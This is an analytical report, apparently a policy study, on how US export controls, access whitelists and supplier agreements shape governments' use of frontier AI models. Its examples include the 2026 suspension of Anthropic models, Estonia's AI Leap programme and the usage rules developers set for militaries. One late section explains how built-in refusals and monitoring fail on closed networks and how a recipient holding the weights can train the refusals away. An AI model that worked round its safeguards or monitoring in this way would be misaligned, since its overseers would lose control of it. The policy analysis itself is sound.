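The third step is settled law. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. The other three steps were new. On the first, Commerce had never treated a model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown. Commerce's letter did not identify the controlled items for which these models were required, and the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered only weights. On the second, BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. On the fourth, Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using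 the military-intelligence provision against every foreigner.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legal theory is plausible but depends on what the government meant to control. A control on weights would be the easiest to defend, but it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards, and barely affect customers, who never receive the weights. A control on dangerous answers is arguable, because instructions for a cyberattack could count as technology. Banning all foreign use on that basis also requires claiming that Anthropic's filters can't block those answers, which was in dispute.

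Congress appears to have shared the doubt about remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that authority. It had not become law when BIS asserted control over remote access to advanced chips in its November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this departs from the bureau's earlier advice that the regulations did not cover selling computing capacity. The rule is about renting chips, so whether querying a model is an export remains open.

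### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of its lawyers in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

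So no judge decided whether the directive was lawful. For a ruling to be useful, a ministry in Legion's position would have had to persuade an American court within days to overrule a national security decision. The ministry's contract with Anthropic would probably not have helped either, since the company was obeying the law.

The dispute ended with commitments from Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's own list is broader. It promised designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. It also promised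 quick notice of serious bypasses of those safeguards, staff and computing capacity for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. In October, President Trump's new AI task force told all developers to report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (bdnews24, 2026), so part of what Anthropic agreed to is now asked of every developer.

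Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these undertakings or if circumstances change, a condition that could cover almost anything. A Portuguese ministry that uses Fable now relies in part on promises between Anthropic and the US government, to which Portugal is not a party.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that private letters settled the matter and left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. The lack of a standard seems the most serious defect for foreign customers, because a published threshold would at least let a ministry judge which models are at risk. Mayer Brown describes one way to provide a threshold, in which BIS could list models by their technical features in a holding category of the export regulations.

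### What allied governments said

The shutdown came three days before the G7 summit opened in Evian, France, with President Emmanuel Macron as host. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored with G7 leaders and company executives how "trusted partners" could get the most advanced models, and that he planned to push for European access.

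Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said it showed the need for more technological sovereignty, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners. French politicians outside the government went further. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a clear "kill switch", and Édouard Philippe, a presidential contender, compared AI to electricity that others can turn off.

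These statements date from the first days of the shutdown, when nobody knew how long it would last. They are good evidence of how exposed allied leaders felt, but not of what their administrations had lost. Macron's two demands are also in tension, since "trusted partner" status would bring France closer to the American system that his spending on French AI is meant to insure against.

### Who chooses the first users

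The trusted-partner list of 26 June was the start of a wider practice. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whom the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI did this at the administration's request and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. Commerce had sent Anthropic a binding order, while OpenAI received a request two weeks after that order, when every developer knew what could follow a refusal.

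The formal basis is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the directive. It asks developers to give federal agencies access to their strongest models before trusted partners receive them, and it rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) relays this report and the White House's reply that participation is voluntary.

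The CNBC report can't easily apply to every user of a restricted model, because OpenAI had admitted 2,000 organisations to Daybreak by September. The government probably has a say only over the first users of the newest models. Even so, an allied agency could meet all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetting criteria and still have to wait.

In early August the White House showed the leading companies a finished framework, which it does not plan to publish. The government would review a model for 30 days before release. The model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Trusted partners would get the model before the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government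 could be a trusted partner. In September companies were still seeking that status without knowing the criteria, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

The list matters most to an allied government in the weeks after a model's first release, when the government's networks may have flaws that the listed American companies are already repairing. ENISA's admission in September shows that a foreign public body can get a restricted model, but not who in Washington agreed or on what grounds. In October Britain won a reversal that restored early testing for one institute, but public accounts of it do not mention early use by the agencies that defend British networks.

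### Can a government lose a foreign model overnight?

After June, "a government that relies on a foreign model can lose it overnight" became a standard argument. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, give the most careful version in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Written out with its assumptions, it has four premises:

1. The government uses the model as a service and does not hold the weights.
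2. The supplier's home government can order the supplier to stop at once, and the supplier will obey.
3. No court or contract will restore the service in time.
4. The government has no adequate substitute it can switch to before the interruption does harm.

The first three premises are enough to show that a government can lose access to the model, but the fourth is needed to show that it can lose the ability to do the work. The June episode almost fully confirmed the second premise, since Anthropic disagreed with the order and complied within hours. It only partly supports the third, because the one lawsuit ended before a ruling. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without any contractual remedy. The first premise holds for most governments that use American frontier models, because the leading developers keep their weights. The fourth depends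 on the task, and most objections to the argument are objections to this premise.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, roughly fifty times the downtime that a cloud service promising 99.9 per cent availability is allowed in a year. An office drafting policy papers could tolerate an outage of that length, but it would be a long one for a hospital. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, however, so few governments can have built anything important on it. The accounts describe interrupted companies, and none names a ministry whose public service stopped. The episode is therefore a poor test of how much damage a withdrawal would do to an administration that had used a model for a year.

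The strongest objection is that other models stayed available. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 still worked, as did GPT-5.5 and, for its existing users, the older Mythos Preview. For many tasks a customer needed only to change the name of the model in its software, though *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, warns that switching may still require new checks on data handling and the quality of the results. But the substitutes were also American, and within two weeks Washington was limiting who could have OpenAI's next model too. A ministry with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI was protected against an order naming one model, but not against one covering every American model above some level of ability.

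Opus 4.8 was a worse substitute in cyber defence. Defenders had Mythos 5 because ordinary models were weaker at the work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss", but does not measure the effect.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the government used the order because it was the only legal tool at hand for taking the models down quickly, not because it was targeting allies. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency with a largely foreign source, and no agency can recall software the way the drug regulator can recall a medicine. Export law applies to foreigners, so the order did too. He adds that the government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the models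 for everyone, giving it about ninety minutes to respond.

Christakis is persuasive about the motive in the first two weeks, when Americans had no access either. That equality ended on 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back and allied ones did not. He also criticises the order for stopping allied defenders but not American criminals. None of the four premises mentions motive, and a ministry's service stops whether or not anyone meant to stop it. Motive does matter for predicting the next withdrawal, but Christakis's reading is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means that an ally can lose a model over a dispute it has no part in and cannot prevent.

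A domestic supplier can also go bankrupt, suffer an attack or lose a court case, and its models may be weaker. Using a weaker model all year can reduce output more than a rare interruption. Suppose a permit office handles 100 applications a day with a foreign model and 90 with a domestic one. If the foreign model is unavailable for 19 days and the office handles nothing in that time, it still handles 34,600 applications in the year, against 32,850 with the domestic model. The office would handle more with the domestic model only if the foreign one were unavailable for more than 36 days. For work of this kind, a government that refuses foreign models because of the June 2026 directive is probably making a mistake.

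This calculation does not apply to network defense, where a single day can matter more than the rest of the year. The two kinds of failure also differ in who can end them. A government can rescue a domestic supplier or change the law that stopped it, but in June the French president could only ask.

The argument therefore holds for particular models but is much weaker for public services. A service would become unable to do its work overnight only if an order covered several suppliers or if only one model could do the task. In June 2026, only cyber defence came close to this.

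### The International Criminal Court's email

An earlier dispute, involving an ordinary office product, arose from sanctions that President Trump authorised in February 2025 against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Its prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person listed. American companies need a licence to provide services to a listed person.

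In May 2025 the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington could shut down an international institution. Microsoft disputed this, saying that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

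Khan lost his Microsoft account in both versions of events, but they differ on whether Microsoft cut him off or the court removed him after consulting Microsoft. The company declined to explain exactly what had happened. Microsoft's statement is also narrower than it may appear, because a company can keep serving an organisation while one of its officials loses access. That distinction made little difference to Khan, but it mattered a great deal to the court's several hundred other staff, whose email kept working.

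Far fewer people lost access in Khan's case than in June 2026, and the American government's intention was much clearer. Washington had targeted Khan personally, and switching to another American provider would not have helped him. The same prohibition would apply to a ChatGPT or Claude account. If Washington sanctioned the whole court, Microsoft could no longer distinguish between Khan and the court, because it would need a licence to serve anyone there.

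## How the arrangements affect what governments deploy

The June directive and the sanctions on Karim Khan cut people off from a service. Most of the time the service keeps running, and a supplier agreement affects a government through ordinary decisions, such as which model a school uses or how long a ministry waits for a new version. A deployment choice has six parts: whether to use a model, which model, for which tasks, where it runs, under which limits, and when. An agreement can change one of these without changing the others.

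### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia offers the best evidence on civil use because its schools programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), has run for a full school year and people outside OpenAI have published figures about it. President Alar Karis announced the programme in February 2025 with support from the education ministry, Estonian companies and private donors, according to *enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* by Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation that runs AI Leap.

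| Part of the choice | What Estonia decided | What OpenAI's involvement seems to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | To give upper-secondary students and their teachers AI tools | Little, since the announcement came before any deal |
| Which model | ChatGPT Edu, underneath a learning app called ITI | A great deal |
| Which tasks | Independent study, feedback, lesson preparation | Little; teachers and students choose |
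| Where it runs | On the supplier's service | A great deal, because ChatGPT Edu comes as a service |
| Under which limits | The app asks guiding questions and holds back ready answers | Something, because OpenAI helped design it |
| When | A trial from October 2025, then a national release in late January 2026 | Unclear for the start; the agreement's end date now sets the next change |

The first row matters most for judging the agreement because Estonia decided to put AI into schools before it had chosen a supplier. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* reported that talks with OpenAI and Anthropic had begun and that others might join. AI Leap's *For Whom and When?* then listed a test of both Google's Gemini and ChatGPT for the summer of 2025.

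Estonia's choice of ChatGPT Edu gave OpenAI a presence in nearly all of the country's 154 upper-secondary schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. That figure does not measure how many students use the app.

| Measure | Students | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Due to receive access in the first phase | 20,000 | AI Leap |
| "Reached" by May 2026 | Over 20,000 | OpenAI |
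| Had opened an account by March 2026 | 7,700 | Apolitical |
| Opened an account in the first school year | About 12,500 | Visak |
| Used the app each month in spring 2026 | 4,000 to 5,700 | Visak |
| Used the app each week in autumn 2026 | About 3,200 | ERR News |

The figure that OpenAI (2026) published at an education forum in London is almost the same as the number of students who were due to receive access from the start, so it seems to count licences. Visak's figures imply that about five in eight of those students opened an account, and that between a fifth and somewhat more than a quarter used the app in a typical month. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with some help from AI, put weekly use in March at just under half of the 7,700 accounts, or about 3,700 students. The autumn figure, from the news site Delfi via ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools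 AI learning platform*, is lower, even though the programme had since opened to all upper-secondary grades and to vocational schools. The two counts may use different methods, so use may not have fallen, but there is no sign that it grew. The foundation considers one active user in six licence holders a solid result for a trial.

Nobody yet knows whether the app helps students learn. When OpenAI launched its schools scheme in January 2026, it described a study with the University of Tartu and Stanford that would follow 20,000 students over time (OpenAI, 2026). Visak puts the number taking part at just over 9,000. The study, led by the Tartu neuroscientist Jaan Aru, examines motivation, persistence, self-regulation and learning strategies. Visak expects the first substantial answers at the end of 2026. He writes that the usage data don't justify claiming better results, which is credible because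 he runs the programme and would gain from claiming that results had improved.

One weakness in the study's design is that OpenAI is both a partner in it and the supplier of the product. Park (2026), in *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, summarised OpenAI's November report on AI in education and checked it against its sources. In that report, OpenAI advises governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto, and accepts that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction do not show learning. A ministry could hold the company to both points.

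### Default settings

By default, ordinary ChatGPT answers a student's question. Estonia and OpenAI designed ITI to respond instead with questions that lead the student towards an answer. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that OpenAI and Estonian scientists built this approach into the product together. An ordinary subscriber has no such influence, so the agreement gave Estonia more say over the model's behaviour than money alone would have bought.

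This setting matters because it may affect how much students learn. In a Turkish experiment, students who practised with a standard GPT-4 interface did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later test without it, according to Business Today's *48% better in practice, 17% lower in tests*. Another group used a version that gave hints, and after losing it they did about as well as students who had never had AI. OpenAI has run a randomised trial of its own study mode, which guides students in a similar way, with over 300 college students preparing for exams. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports scores about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics and an inconclusive difference in neuroscience. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and university students revising for an exam have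 more reason to put up with questions than a sixteen-year-old with homework due.

Estonian students mostly disliked ITI's questions, and their main complaint to Visak's team was that it asks too many. Satisfaction averaged 3.07 out of 5, and Park reports a net promoter score of −27.5, which means that more students would not recommend the app than would warmly recommend it. These figures are rough because only 182 students answered, but ERR News also reports that students go back to ordinary ChatGPT because it is quicker. At a meeting of the programme's partners, covered in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, Aru argued that a tool that makes students think step by step supports learning better, though students may still prefer another.

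Defaults therefore seem to have a strong effect on people who keep using the product and none on those who switch to another chatbot. A default that a ministry accepts from its supplier probably matters more in offices than in schools, because students can easily switch, while a clerk whose employer blocks every other chatbot can't. The Estonian evidence does not cover offices.

### Price and credits

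Estonia's agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and AI Leap has opened a tender for the next contract. ERR News reports that the foundation will pay up to €2 million before tax from March 2027 to the end of August 2028 for at least 20,000 student and 10,000 teacher accounts, with room to grow to 42,000 and 19,000. Over those 18 months, that is at most €3.70 per account per month at the smaller size and €1.80 at the larger, including adaptation and support as well as licences. By comparison, an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month.

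At these prices, cost is unlikely to decide whether a rich country gives its students a chatbot, but it can decide which one. A supplier that wants a national reference customer can bid close to nothing, and the Tartu ethicists who assessed AI Leap's risks listed a later price increase among them. The tender at least lets other companies challenge OpenAI's position. If another company wins, the 2025 agreement will have determined which model schools used for about a year and a half. If OpenAI wins, it will be hard to tell from outside whether the reason was a better product or a head start.

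Credits affect more parts of a government's deployment decision than a discount does. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access to Daybreak, its restricted service for cyber defenders. The company wants recipients to use up the money within six months. It will start in the United States with water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. It said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks, but the announcement reserves no share for them.

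Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. Recipients can't spend it on a rival's model or on a technician to install the repairs, and providing the service presumably costs OpenAI less than the face value. Still, $1 billion over six months is about $167 million a month. NATO's busiest month with OpenAI's models would cost between $0.5 million and $8 million at list prices, so the credits could support about 20 to 330 organisations working at that volume.

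The documented case is American and much smaller. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams reviewed code and configurations, wrote patches and confirmed that they worked without interrupting the water supply. An underfunded utility may well be unable to do such a review without this help, so of all the channels, credits are the most likely to change *whether* an agency deploys.

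However, the six-month target rewards agencies for using tokens, even if they have nobody to fix the flaws they find. In the seventh month, an agency must pay for further use, find another sponsor or stop. A partner country that takes the offer would do well to decide which before the first scan.

### Training and the supplier's staff

Training mainly affects which tasks people use a model for. OpenAI reports that more than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan completed training on ChatGPT Edu, and that 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about one per user per day. This suggests that many teachers had tried it but few had rebuilt their work around it, which is unsurprising after one month.

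A supplier's staff can also influence which company's models new tools are built on. At a presidential hackathon in Estonia, more than 150 participants formed about 30 teams, and OpenAI's mentors helped them use Codex to build classroom tools, including a maths feedback coach and a tutor for science subjects. A team trained by Google would probably have built similar tools on Google's models. In Slovakia, a group in the education ministry used OpenAI's agents to draft new professional standards for teachers, so a product supplied for teaching was also used to write state policy. The company says this turned months of work into hours. That saving applies to the drafting, and it would matter more to know how much checking the draft needed and what teachers thought of it.

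Suppliers and programme managers like to report time saved, but their figures vary widely. Slovak university staff estimated about five hours a week in an early survey that OpenAI cites. In AI Leap's first-year survey, 723 Estonian teachers estimated 1.8 hours on average, according to Park. Both figures are estimates by people who chose to respond. I expect the lower one to apply better to other countries, if only because it comes from a larger published survey of ordinary school teachers, but neither survey measured what respondents did with the time.

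### Greek rules and OpenAI's limits on adaptation

Local law can change a deployment more than the supplier does. In May 2026, eight months after Greece signed with OpenAI, its education and digital governance ministries issued a joint decision on AI in secondary schools. Schools take part voluntarily, and trained teachers supervise. Each participating school names a coordinator and assesses the effect on privacy before it starts. The decision also forbids fully automated grading and the profiling of students or teachers. Park takes this description from OpenAI's report, so it is the supplier's account. The rules go well beyond a usage policy, and the agreement quite possibly prompted them, since a ministry running a pilot needs rules sooner than one without.

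Changes to the model itself depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI set out its limits in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). It says it will not let its models, in any deployment, enable harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localisation may alter language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Added material must also be labelled.

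Suppose a government bans all reporting on the trial of an opposition leader. The ban is legal under the country's own laws, and the government asks OpenAI for a national version of ChatGPT that complies with it.

| Request | Likely result under OpenAI's stated limits |
|---|---|
| Use formal language and the national curriculum | Allowed |
| Leave out the trial | Allowed as a legal requirement, with a notice in each affected answer |
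| Leave out the trial without a notice | Refused |
| Describe the trial as fair | Refused as the model's own statement; a labelled government statement might pass |
| Report which citizens ask about the trial | Refused, under the red lines on surveillance and persecution |

The policy is least settled on the case in the second row. Leaving out a trial changes the balance of facts about a politician, which localisation is not supposed to do, yet the rule on notices assumes that OpenAI will sometimes comply with such laws. If an election is a month away, the omission also comes close to eroding civic participation, which is a red line. Reasonable people at OpenAI could decide this either way, and neither the government nor its citizens would have a neutral body to appeal to. The notice still helps, because a user who reads that information about a court case was left out because of a law knows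 to look elsewhere.

A government ministry could also avoid the notice by building its own assistant through the API and instructing it to avoid a subject, since the promise concerns OpenAI's own consumer products. The red lines would still apply, but a bland refusal to discuss court cases might not cross them. It is also unclear whether a school product such as ChatGPT Edu counts as one that OpenAI offers "directly to consumers". Outsiders could easily check the policy by putting the same hundred political questions to a national version and the ordinary one, and comparing the omissions.

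Estonia's AI Leap programme commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine it. One of the 12 risks in the centre's analysis is "value drift", in which an app under a foreign provider's control conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The limits that stop an illiberal government from distorting ChatGPT's answers also stop a democratic one from correcting them beyond language, tone and teaching method. The centre lists lower quality and weaker security as a risk of building a purely domestic product, so it did not recommend one as an easy solution.

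### Security conditions and timing

Security conditions decide where a model runs, and sometimes whether an office may use it at all. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes a plan, as of January 2026, to offer its tools to German government agencies through SAP and Delos, a cloud built to meet the state's strictest rules on privacy, security and legal oversight. An agency that may not send files to an ordinary American cloud could use the model through Delos, so the arrangement may permit deployments that would otherwise not happen. However, a special hosting route usually receives new versions later than the public one.

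The recipient sets conditions in the Estonian tender too. The provider may not train models on what users type, and schools, teachers and administrators may not read the conversations. The second condition protects students' privacy, but it also makes it harder for teachers to notice when a student is in trouble.

Deployment timing depends on the supplier's schedule as well as the government's. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5 because of decisions in Washington and at Anthropic. In schools, the delays have mostly come from caution. OpenAI describes giving teachers access first and starting students in small pilots, and about 900 Estonian students tried ITI before its national release. OpenAI's agreement ends in February and the new service starts in March, so students could face an inconvenient change of model in the middle of a school year.

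### Britain and Abu Dhabi

The British government used OpenAI's technology on a large scale before it signed a memorandum with the company in July 2025. In the last three months of 2024, using only Microsoft's ordinary licences, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. They reported saving 26 minutes a day on average.

A separate evaluation from the same trial period gives reason for caution about self-reported gains. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 Copilot licences and found that most users were satisfied, but it found no robust evidence that the time they saved had made the department more productive. Most of the licences went to volunteers, which if anything should have biased the results in Copilot's favour.

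Britain has also held back a system because of its own test results. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the government's website, used OpenAI's models in its first public pilot. Nearly 70 per cent of users found the answers useful, but in January 2024 the Government Digital Service judged that they were not accurate enough for an official site and continued testing. The government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, and two years after the Service's decision it chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, beginning with help for job seekers. The timing is consistent with the memorandum having influenced the choice of model, though Anthropic might have won the work without it.

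In Abu Dhabi's permit project, the agreement seems to have shaped the task as well as the model, since OpenAI is helping to convert the regulations that its model will work from. The pilot was new in November 2026 and was unlikely to have produced useful results by then. Useful measures would be the time officials take per application and the share of decisions they reverse on appeal, each compared with the year before the model was introduced.

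### Would they have adopted anyway?

The countries that sign with OpenAI are not a random sample. A government that is already keen on AI, with good networks and trained staff, is more likely to sign and also more likely to use AI without signing. Any comparison between those that signed and those that did not therefore mixes two things:

difference in use = effect of the agreement + difference that would have existed anyway

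Many Estonian students were using AI before the AI Leap programme began. Margit Sutrop's *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* cites a study from early 2024 in which 90 per cent of upper-secondary students had already used AI in their studies, mostly through free commercial apps. Granström and Oppi's *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* reports a survey of 15,631 students in grades 6 to 12 that same year, which gives Estonia an unusually good record of student AI use before the programme. An agreement could add little to the number of students using AI, but it could change which AI they used and what their teachers told them about it.

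The programme had more room to raise AI use among teachers. In autumn 2024, 47 per cent of teachers told researchers that they had not used AI tools at work, which implies that 53 per cent had. In AI Leap's survey after the first year, 794 of 828 teachers, or 96 per cent, had used them. The programme does not account for all of this 43-point rise, because the second survey covered only teachers in the programme who chose to reply, and teachers everywhere were taking up AI in those two years. If use in a similar country without a programme had risen by 30 points over the same period, the effect would be nearer 13 points, before any correction for who replied. The 30 is invented for illustration, and a government would need the real figure to estimate the programme's effect.

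A survey that OpenAI uses comes close to such a comparison. The think tank ThinkYoung questioned 500 students in each of ten European countries in spring 2026, and 79 per cent overall had used AI for homework. Five of the countries (Britain, Estonia, Germany, Greece and Italy) have some agreement with OpenAI, while Austria, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden are not among the thirteen known partners. Comparing the two groups would settle little, because the survey came after the agreements and the British and German ones are not mainly about schools. A result more relevant to ministries, which Park found in ThinkYoung's report, is that 36 per cent of students without guidance from a teacher had AI do their assignments for them, against 18 per cent of those with guidance. Better schools may have both more guidance and more conscientious students, but if guidance causes even part of the gap,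 it matters more than which chatbot students use.

The evidence is strongest that these arrangements affect which model people use and how it behaves by default. Without the agreement, Estonia's schools would not have had this version of ChatGPT. It is fairly reasonable to infer, though not directly shown, that credits lead poor agencies to act, that training changes which tasks staff hand over, and that a memorandum helps its signatory win later work. The order of events in Estonia and Britain suggests that the arrangements have only a small effect on whether rich, already interested countries adopt AI at all. Kazakhstan or Jordan might be different, but the figures for those countries come from OpenAI, and the "over 1 million students" who "engaged" with Jordan's assistant could include anyone who opened it once.

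A staggered rollout would give a much better answer. Twenty-four offices that do similar work, such as regional permit offices, would start in random order, six every three months. The offices still waiting would provide a comparison with what happens without the rollout, including any use of ordinary ChatGPT by staff on their own. In each group of six, three offices would get the supplier's package and three would get the same amount of money to spend on any model or none, which would separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of having a budget. Independent reviewers who don't know which offices used the model would check a sample of decisions for errors. With 24 offices, the trial would detect only large effects.

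Estonia released ITI to all its students in grades 10 and 11 at once, and Kazakhstan's school deployment spans all 20 regions. TechDefused describes the Estonian study as a large randomised trial. If the researchers randomly assign students to different versions of the app, they can find out which version teaches better, but not what the deal with OpenAI added to Estonian schools, because there is no group of students in those grades without the app. Chile is in a better position to measure the effect of its own deal, because its joint committee with OpenAI is to pick the first agencies and could draw lots for their order.

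## Usage rules for foreign militaries and security services

Armies and intelligence services often want to use AI in ways the developer forbids, unlike schools and permit offices, which seldom do. Military and intelligence work includes finding targets and intercepting phone calls, so the developer's usage policy can conflict with decisions that a state regards as its own.

### How a company can bind a state

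An AI company's usage rules bind a foreign defence ministry only because the ministry accepts them when it buys the service. The company can write the rules into the contract, build refusals into the model, monitor use and end the service. How well each of these measures works depends on where the model runs.

| Means | On the supplier's cloud | On a closed network | Recipient holds the weights |
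|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Apply | Apply, but the supplier rarely learns of a breach | Apply as licence terms, with the same problem |
| Built-in refusals | Work, and the supplier can change them at any time | Work as delivered | Work until the recipient trains them away |
| Monitoring | Works as far as privacy promises allow | Works only if the supplier gets logs or has cleared staff inside | Does not work |
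| Termination | Works at once | Works slowly, through expired licences and missing updates | Does not work |

Refusals limit military use less than they seem to, because a model receives the request but not its purpose. A request to translate an Arabic phone call looks the same whether it comes from an aid agency or from officers choosing a target. Refusals work better against requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as requests for working attack code.

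Contract terms do little on their own either. To win a lawsuit against an army, the supplier would need evidence, and the army would classify it. The terms are mainly useful because they let the supplier stop the service without breaching the contract.

A supplier can sometimes keep oversight of its model on a closed network. Under its 2026 agreement with the US Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), OpenAI keeps control of its classifiers and monitoring in a classified deployment, and its own security-cleared engineers support the deployment, according to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War*. A foreign army that wanted the same arrangement would have to give employees of an American company access to its secrets, and few would. Without such access, the supplier knows very little about how its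 product is used. In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers (Microsoft 2025).

### Five companies' rules

| Company | Rule on military and intelligence use | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons development or use; national security and intelligence work only after review and approval | In force since 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No weapons design or use, domestic surveillance or malicious cyber operations; selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | General policy updated 15 September 2025; page on exceptions dated 16 March 2026 |
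| Google | Dropped its promise not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians; human oversight of decisions that could injure people | AI code of conduct of 1 April 2025; related terms clarified 15 November 2026 |
| Meta | Named allies may use its Llama models for national security | Late 2024; extended September 2025 |

OpenAI used to ban military use. In early 2024 it changed its terms to allow national security uses that fit its mission, as Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press (AP) in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the revision of 10 January 2024 only as making the policy clearer, so a ministry that wants to know what changed has to compare the old and new texts itself.

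OpenAI's current usage rules let it grant a partner exceptions to some of its bans, but only for the use and under the conditions it has approved. NATO's cyber defence work presumably needs such an exception. Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also considers democratic government, human rights and independent oversight, so being an American ally is not enough. A monarchy such as the UAE could host OpenAI's data centre without its army qualifying for an exception.

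The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law. They do not rule out help with choosing targets, although systems that automate much of that work get closer scrutiny. People need not approve every action if they have already decided the type of target, the area and the time limits.

OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. An ally's bulk interception of a neighbouring country's calls would fall outside this definition, though OpenAI's separate ban on helping with gross violations of human rights might still apply.

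Anthropic's exceptions are narrower. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) says the company may adapt its rules to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Its example is foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* illustrates with human trafficking and covert influence campaigns. The bans on weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance stay in place. Anthropic decides who qualifies based on the agency's legal authority, safeguards, independent and democratic oversight, and willingness to keep talking to the company. These criteria do not exclude allied agencies. For a French service, however, "foreign" intelligence would include intelligence about Americans, a case that Anthropic does not address.

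The exceptions also apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a level on Anthropic's scale of risk and protection. Anthropic has released its most capable models at Level 3 since May 2025. If Anthropic applies the limit strictly, an allied agency with an exception must use a weaker model for its intelligence work.

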